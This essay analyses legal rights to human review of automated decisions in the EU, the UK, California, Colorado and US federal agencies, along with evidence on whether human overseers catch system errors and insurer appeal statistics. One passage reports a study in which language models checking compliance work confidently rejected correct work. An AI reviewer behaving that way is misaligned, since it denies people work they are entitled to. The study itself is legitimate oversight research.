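- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors that produced it.

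The deployer can meet the last requirement without disclosing source code, model weights or other trade secrets. On paper, this review is more demanding than California's, mainly because the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, such as the CV itself and not only the score and the data extracted from it.

The phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the right to human review. The statute does not define it, and an employer with 20,000 rejected applicants could argue that reviewing even a few hundred costs too much. The 2024 act had required human review on appeal where it was "technically feasible", except where this was not in the person's own interests. A human can nearly always read a file, so that condition would rarely have excused anyone from providing review, while cost can excuse many more.

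The right to correct data is also limited. It covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A person can use it to correct a wrong employment date, but would need the review to seek a better score.

Colorado's test is broader than the GDPR's or California's. It covers any decision that a system "materially influences", meaning the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A decision can meet this test even when a human is fully involved.

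The exemptions narrow this scope, and several affect the decisions that people most need to challenge. Healthcare providers in Colorado and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from the notice and review duties except as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and some further information if they use it to decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying. Together, these provisions exclude many refusals of medical cover from the new right to review.

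Technologies for fraud prevention and identity verification are also outside the definition of a consequential decision. Decisions on eligibility for public benefits are otherwise covered, but a decision to suspend a benefit over suspected fraud could escape review if regulators read this exclusion broadly. The law exempts medical devices under federal oversight, advertising, tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, and general chatbots whose terms forbid using their output in consequential decisions. Schools and colleges can rely on their existing procedures for student records.

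### The attorney general's draft rules

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law published an interim draft of them on 6 October 2026 and held a public hearing on 26 October.

Business groups think the draft rules require too much. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department has offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that does not bind it later. The Chamber's complaint is fair for companies that have to train reviewers to meet a standard still in draft.

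The draft would also let people see the final score or ranking a system gave them, and would require deployers to name the sources of their data. Crenshaw would limit both disclosures to categories, arguing that people could use a score to infer how a company's model works and that a deployer cannot trace every source behind its suppliers' data. Categories are much less useful to the person affected, because someone who learns only that an employer used "public records" does not know which court or database to ask for a correction.

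Crenshaw contends that, for human review, the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the draft goes beyond this. That leaves out most of the statutory definition. The act itself also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, bars the reviewer from defaulting to the system's output, and specifies the information the reviewer must have.

Privacy and consumer groups object that the draft is too lenient. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called it a positive step. But Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, told the hearing that many of its rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Rejected applicants cannot sue under it, so it matters more how strictly the department writes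 and applies the rules.

### US federal agencies lose the opt-out

For decisions by the US federal government, the nearest equivalent is two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which instructs agencies on how to operate. M-24-10, issued under President Biden in March 2024, set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" AI. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 under President Trump and uses the term "high-impact" AI.

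| What agencies had to provide | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Yes, where practicable; not for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations | Dropped |
| Notice to a person after an adverse decision | Yes | No longer among the minimum practices |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
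| Human oversight and training | Yes | Kept |

The new administration kept the appeal but dropped the notice that would prompt people to use it. In the earlier formula, fewer people can know about the system (*k*) even if review is as accurate as before (*r*). Other laws often require an agency to give notice of an adverse decision, so people may still learn that they lost a benefit, but they are less likely to learn that software played a part.

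The opt-out in M-24-10 was not absolute. Besides the exceptions in the table, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice in writing. Both memoranda were instructions to agencies, so neither gave individuals a right to sue.

### What a nominal human is worth to a deployer

Like the GDPR, the UK's Article 22C and the California ADMT rules have a loophole for decisions that involve a person, but none of these laws accepts every kind of involvement. The EU guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement and require more than a "token gesture", the UK requires the person to have a meaningful role, and California has its three-part test. But the deployer is the first to apply these tests, usually with nobody checking, and a real review costs far more than a nominal one.

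If an employer receives 10,000 applications, a recruiter who spends ten seconds confirming each result needs about 28 hours. Reading each application properly, at ten minutes each, takes about 1,670 hours, close to a full year's work for one person. The employer could use the term "human review" for either process in its privacy notice, and applicants would have no way to tell which one they got. An employer that chose the ten-second check may also have stopped telling applicants about the system, as Levitina warned.

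Courts can treat a decision as automated despite token human review, but only if a case reaches them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A job applicant who receives a polite rejection has much less basis for a challenge than these drivers, who had a union's support and had clearly lost their work.

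Colorado's law applies more widely, covering decisions influenced by a score whether or not a human is involved, so there is little to gain from adding a nominal human reviewer. The draft rules go further by presuming material influence whenever the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and removes the incentive to conduct human review at all.

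Crenshaw is right that the trigger does a poor job of separating a recruiter who clicks through a tool's recommendations from one who reviews each application carefully. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 800 of 1,000 applicants. The first recruiter rejects the same 800, and the presumption covers all of them. The second studies every application, reaches an independent view and agrees with the tool in 720 of the 800 cases. The presumption covers those 720 rejections too, although the tool may have changed none of them.

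The employer can rebut the presumption, however, by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. An employer that keeps records can show this for the careful recruiter but not for the other one. Employers therefore still have an incentive to review properly, and it now favours real review over nominal review. The rule does create paperwork for honest employers. But it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer, which has the evidence, because the applicant has no access to what the recruiter did.

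Crenshaw also asks the department to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because these tools involve no discretion. This exclusion would create a large gap, because it could leave out data matches like HMRC's.

### One rejected applicant under four laws

A hypothetical applicant for a warehouse supervisor job lists twelve years of experience on her CV. The employer's software extracts only two and scores her at 48 out of 100, below the cut-off of 60. She receives a standard rejection, and nobody has read her application.

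In the EU, the employer needs one of the three grounds because it has made a solely automated decision with a significant effect. With 300 applicants, it would struggle to show that automation was necessary, so the rejection is probably unlawful. With 30,000, it has a better case, and she can then demand human intervention and contest the result. If she asks for an explanation, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports giving her a useful answer, such as that she would have passed with five more years of experience, which would immediately show her the mistake. If an outside company produced the score and the employer drew strongly on it, she could also cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the company itself made an automated decision about her.

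In the UK, the employer may automate the rejection however many people apply, but has to tell her about it, hear her side and involve a human if she asks. If the software also used sensitive data, such as an illness she mentioned to explain a gap in her CV, the employer would need her explicit consent or one of the narrower legal grounds.

In California, she should have received a notice before the software scored her. If the employer claims the hiring exception, she can neither opt out nor appeal. She can argue that software that turns twelve years into two does not work for the employer's purpose, but the employer makes that assessment first. She can still ask how the system processed her data and request a correction, though a correction would not oblige the employer to reconsider her.

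In Colorado she gets an explanation within 30 days, a way to correct the figure, and a human review if one is commercially reasonable. The reviewer would have to consider the primary evidence, including her CV, which shows the twelve years.

The answers change with what the recruiter did.

| Law | Nobody reads the application | A recruiter confirms the score without reading it | A recruiter reads the application, weighs the score and rejects her |
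|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Unlawful without one of the three grounds; human intervention if the ground is contract or consent | The same in law, but she has to find out | No right to human review; an explanation under AI Act Article 86, probably from December 2027 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Lawful with safeguards, unless the data are sensitive | The same in law, but she has to find out | No right to human review |
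| California, ADMT rules | Notice and access; opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | The same, because the recruiter fails the three-part test | The ADMT rules do not apply |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction and review if commercially reasonable | The same | The same if the score affected the outcome |

None of these provisions requires the employer to keep the job open while she waits for a review, so the employer may already have hired someone else as warehouse supervisor by the time a reviewer finds the missing ten years.

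## Do human overseers notice when a system is wrong?

All of these laws depend on *h*, the chance that an overseer catches a wrong output, but none sets a minimum for it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the classic statement of doubt about whether overseers catch errors, surveys 41 documents that prescribe oversight of public-sector systems. The documents include laws and bills from around the world, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare.

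### Green's two claims and his proposal

Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct about three times as often as they really were. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode risk scores, but often made the outcome worse. They frequently detained defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

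Green's second claim is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Agencies can also promote an algorithm and then play down its role when challenged. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

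Green thinks the second claim would hold even if oversight worked, because good quality control would make it harder to argue that an agency should not use a system at all. Experiments on error detection can test the first claim, but they cannot settle this political judgement.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that the people overseeing it can do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with the city council deciding. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, so its effect depends on how hard that evidence is to produce. Green's own evidence dates from 2021 or earlier.

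### Experiments since 2022

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in 2026, compared doctors' real consultations with and without help from a chatbot built on a large language model. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale. It shows little about whether they would notice its errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was mostly right and the doctors agreed with it.

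To measure whether people catch a system's errors, researchers need to know where those errors are. Three other experiments meet this condition, but none used a large language model.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

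One group decided without AI advice. A second group got advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and Germans. A third got advice from a "fair" AI, which didn't use those two inputs. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. People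 can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. The experiment rewarded the professionals for picking high performers and not for being fair, so they might behave differently at a company that penalised discrimination.

In a 2023 experiment, 40 clinicians in China diagnosed torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, therefore cites the experiment as an example of Article 14's provision on automation bias failing, but the full results look much better for oversight.

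| Share of correct diagnoses | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 87.2% | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| Scans the AI got right | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Scans the AI got wrong | 77% | 0% | 67% |

Wrong advice from the AI cut clinicians' accuracy on the affected scans from about 77% to 67%. But they still caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, and their total mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. Automation bias explains a large share of the remaining errors partly because the AI had prevented most of the others.

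The clinicians did not notice the bias in themselves. The researchers had shown them examples of the AI's right and wrong diagnoses beforehand and told them not to rely on it completely. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. A duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself.

In a mammography experiment, radiologists did much worse when an AI suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.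 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a usable product would be. The knee clinicians had an advantage because they saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis and had already seen it fail. But the two tasks also differed, so how much these precautions helped is unknown.

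### Screeners who overruled a faulty score

The best-known evidence in favour of human overseers comes from real decisions made in 2016 and 2017 at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. A glitch set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did in 11,802 referrals.

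The call workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. They sent the highest-risk families for investigation about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. Social workers who visited the underestimated families in the 11-to-15 band later provided services to more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that band. This suggests the call workers recognised real risks and were not just ignoring the tool.

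Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-scoring cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 57% of the cases that had this label by mistake, which is lower than the 66% for all cases with the label but still more than half. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since most scoring errors were small and the score was only one of the factors workers had to consider.

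De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to two factors. The workers could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. A retrospective study cannot separate these factors. If learning without the tool matters, results may get worse as new workers who have always had a score replace experienced staff.

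Even these workers corrected individual cases without identifying the glitch that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the tool's inputs on screen might have exposed it, but might also have led workers to trust those inputs and stop checking the records.

Green mentions this study but gives more weight to research with contrary findings. The study refutes the strongest version of his claim, that people cannot do this work at all. His demand for evidence about each arrangement is still justified, because few deployers can assume that their staff have the same records, experience and time as Allegheny's.

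### Errors caught and errors created

An overseer can also make things worse by reversing correct outputs. This risk is greater when a system is usually right, because the overseer sees many more correct outputs than wrong ones.

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 cases, 4 of which the system got wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors, which corrects 2 cases, but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 196 correct outputs, which creates about 10 new errors. The review raises the number of wrong decisions from 4 to about 12.

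In general, if *e* is the system's error rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses, then

**error rate after review = e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f**

Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the example, *f* would have to be below about 1%. The last row of the table scales the results of the knee experiment to 200 readings. The other rows are invented.

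| Per 200 cases | System errors | h | f | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 50% | 5% | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Fewer wrong reversals | 4 | 50% | 1% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Less accurate system | 40 | 50% | 5% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Knee scans | 18.2 | 67% | 0.7% | 12.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |

A reviewer who improves the decisions of a poor system makes those of an accurate system worse. The knee clinicians succeeded mainly because they hardly ever rejected a correct diagnosis.

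A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. The reviewer in the starting example reverses about 12 of 200 outputs, but only 2 of those reversals are right, and the number of errors triples. Green reports that the EU's data protection authorities and the UK's regulator have both warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. An inspector who applied this test without checking whether the reversals were right would approve of this reviewer.

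The arithmetic weights all errors equally, but some are often worse than others. If the 200 cases are refusals of a benefit, the reviewer gets 2 eligible people their money and also pays about 10 ineligible people. Someone who considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment would judge the benefit and harm to be equal. For the same reason, it matters which way the reviewer can change a decision. Under California's SB 947, the reviewer can block a dismissal but cannot impose one, so a wrong reversal harms the employer and not the worker.

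AI systems that check other AI systems can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments in which language models checked compliance work, with the evidence of any error always visible. Detailed records of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. The models could still tell good work from bad about as well as before, but they needed less suspicion to reject work, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal this shift. The result may not carry over to people, but it is still a good reason to measure *h* and *f* separately for any overseer.

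### What an overseer needs

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, set out four conditions for effective oversight, which Sterz and colleagues had proposed in 2024. The overseer needs

- the power to change the outcome;
- enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risks;
- self-control, which a tired or drunk person lacks; and
- suitable motives, meaning the will to do the job properly.

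Sterz and colleagues consider oversight ineffective if any of the four is missing. The laws deal mostly with the first two.

People who have the authority to override a system may not use it. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Managers can make this worse by measuring staff on how many cases they finish, since overriding usually takes longer than agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff with such targets be able to override the system without harming their careers, and that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

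Lawmakers often hope that explanations will give overseers the knowledge they need. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports an experiment comparing local explanations, which concern the particular output, with global ones, which concern how the system works more generally. When the AI was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The local explanations made good advice more persuasive but gave no protection against bad advice.

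The Allegheny workers had no explanations from the tool, but they had records that did not depend on it. Independent evidence like this can contradict the tool when it is wrong. An explanation comes from the same system as the error, so it can repeat the error in a plausible form.

Checking an AI's decisions takes time. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, but a deployer who gives staff 15 seconds per case should at least tell them which cases to focus on.

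The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A deployer can create the same obstacle by letting staff accept an output with one click but requiring a written reason to reject it. Dropping the requirement might lead staff to reject more correct outputs, but asking for a short reason for both choices would at least remove the form's bias towards acceptance.

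Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Another option is to hide the AI's diagnosis whenever it falls in a range where it is more likely to mislead than to help. An estimate based on the knee experiment's results suggests that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but the experiment did not test it with clinicians.

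Experience helps overseers notice when a system is wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of AI for detecting collapsed lungs, summarizes earlier findings that junior doctors gain most from correct AI advice and lose most from wrong advice. An employer who uses AI to replace experienced staff with cheaper, less experienced staff therefore also weakens human oversight of the AI.

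Motives are the hardest condition to regulate. In follow-up interviews and workshops for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Better guidance and feedback cost little compared with hiring more staff, but they won't help much if the employer benefits from the system's errors.

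### When the system is better than the person

Agencies and companies often adopt a system because it predicts more accurately than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, that illustrates the problem. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap on such cases may now be larger.

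A person who is less accurate than a system can still be a useful check on it. In the knee experiment, the clinicians alone were less accurate than the AI alone, but clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either. This can happen when people and the system make different mistakes and people can tell which cases to question. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and consider it more demanding than taking over when a system fails or detecting its errors. It may also depend on how people work with the system. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, recent research suggests that language models help doctors more when the doctors have training in AI or use the model as part of a collaborative diagnosis.

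A system's accuracy in tests applies only while it works as it did in those tests. During a glitch, Allegheny's tool was less reliable than its developers had intended, and the workers made up for part of the difference. Nobody could have known in advance which inputs would fail. Some decisions also involve more than a prediction. A model may estimate well whether a defendant will be arrested again, but a judge has to weigh considerations that the model leaves out.

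The objection is strongest for routine decisions by a very accurate system. If the system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the review adds more errors than it removes unless the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than about 1 in 400 correct outputs. Few people are likely to be that careful when errors are so rare. Their time would probably be better spent on unusual cases, complaints and overall patterns. Green accepts that an algorithm can make most or all decisions where it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, but he first requires rigorous evidence that it is trustworthy.

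### Testing the overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two broad ways for regulators to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists. Researchers can also run an empirical test to see whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

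Punzi and colleagues provide a detailed checklist for recruitment systems. One question is whether overseers can correct a misread CV or change a ranking. That question could have exposed the weakness in the case of the warehouse applicant whose ten years of experience disappeared. But an employer could truthfully answer yes even if no recruiter ever opened a rejected CV. A checklist can therefore rule out arrangements that are bound to fail without showing that the others work.

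A deployer can test this more directly by mixing cases with known wrong outputs into an overseer's normal work and counting how many the overseer catches. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in a laboratory study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. In a live system, the deployer would use invented or old files, or stop the planted cases before they affected anyone.

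A useful test needs a fair number of planted errors. If an overseer catches 10 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people who find one in every third file will start looking harder. At a realistic rate of 2%, 100 planted errors have to be spread over 5,000 cases. A large benefits agency could get through that many cases in weeks, but a small employer would have to rely on tests by the developer or pool results with other users.

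Another weakness of planted errors is that they only cover mistakes the tester has thought of. A tester who does not know that airline data miss ferry journeys will not plant that mistake. Random re-decision can find such faults. The deployer draws a random sample of finished cases, and a second person decides each one from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the first person's decision. Any disagreement is then investigated.

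Reading 500 applications at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to read all 10,000 in the earlier example. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the sample would contain only about ten errors, too few to measure *h* very precisely. It would also contain about 490 correct outputs, so it would give a better estimate of *f*. The two methods therefore work best together.

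Both need a reliable right answer. The knee researchers could use surgical findings, or a panel of three specialists for patients who had not had surgery. Hiring has no equivalent, and two careful recruiters may disagree about the same applicant. Langer and colleagues raise the same problem for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A deployer can still test for clear mistakes, such as a wrong employment date or a medical record attached to the wrong patient.

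Langer and colleagues are also concerned about the cost of testing and how often deployers would have to repeat the tests as systems and staff change. They suggest combining the methods, for example by requiring an empirical test when a checklist leaves doubt. That seems too lenient for high-volume decisions about jobs, benefits or medical cover. The deployer already has the cases and staff needed for a test, and a checklist can look satisfactory even when overseers are catching almost no errors.

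The results of planted-error tests should also affect whether a process counts as automated. The EDPS proposes that deployers treat a process as automated by default if operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and a planted-error test would provide evidence of that reliance. If officials catch only 3 of 100 planted errors, the deployer can hardly argue that the officials' involvement is meaningful.

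## Do people use opt-outs and appeals, and what do the results reveal?

Deployers could measure how many errors their overseers miss, but few are required to. The people affected can also reveal errors if they act on what they know. An applicant knows how long she has worked, and a patient knows whether he can get out of bed alone. The best figures on how often people act come from American health insurers, which must report what happens when patients appeal. There is much less data on opt-outs. California's opt-out rules, for example, do not yet bind businesses that already use automated decision-making technology.

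### Appeals against refusals of medical care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the fullest figures.

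In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%) of the 52.8 million requests they decided. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (roughly 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed (roughly 380,000). Nobody challenged the remaining 3.6 million or so denials.

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these government figures do not separate those decisions from the ones staff made alone. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology. For now, the figures mainly show how people respond when a large organisation turns them down, with or without AI.

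KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier one and leaves out urgent requests, so the fall in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% does not necessarily mean that insurers became stricter. Insurers only had to publish percentages, not the number of appeals, so it is unclear what share of patients appealed in 2025.

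Appeals succeed most often when insurers refuse admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to these facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

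### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the nursing facility denials were wrong, but the figure covers only the denials that people appealed.

If an insurer denies 10,000 claims and people appeal 10% of the denials, it reviews 1,000. Say it reverses 80% of those. Assuming for now that every appeal decision is correct, 800 denials were wrong and 200 were right, but nobody knows whether the other 9,000 were right. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if all 9,000 were right, to 98%, if all 9,000 were wrong.

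In general, if people appeal a share *a* of the denials and the insurer reverses a share *v* of those appeals, then

**a × v ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ a × v + (1 − a)**

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate moves the whole range up without narrowing it.

The table applies this to the figures above and to two other types of facility from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). It also includes traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

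| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
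| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% | 95% |

The true figure depends on how appealed denials differ from the rest. If patients and doctors mostly appeal the denials that look clearly wrong, the others should contain fewer errors. The three types of facility fit this idea, since the reversal rate is lower where the appeal rate is higher, but they treat very different patients. The trend over time suggests otherwise. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still reversed more than eight in ten appeals every year. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the reversal rate should have dropped. This suggests that at least some people who don't appeal would win, though it is weak evidence about most of the 3.6 million unchallenged denials.

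A reversal also may not mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later. Or an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the appeal from going to an independent reviewer, because losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. If 300 of the 800 reversals in the example happened for such reasons, the lower limit would fall from 8% to 5%. Insurers can wrongly uphold denials too, which would raise the upper limit to 100%.

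Whether a missing document counts as an error depends on what the figure is for. An engineer testing a review system would not fault the system for a document it never received, but a patient who needed the care still went without it for several days.

Checking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed would narrow the range. Suppose that independent doctors review 400 of the 9,000 in the example and find 60 (15%) wrong. About 1,350 of the 9,000 are then probably wrong, and adding the 800 reversals brings the total to about 2,150, or 21.5% of all denials. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 18% and 25%, a range of about 7 percentage points instead of 90.

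### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The claim that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used an AI tool with a "90% error rate" is also based on a reversal rate. The figure comes from a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

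The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance business paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The tool, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays. It estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

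The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement. Potter also cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections, and that some plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 for care.

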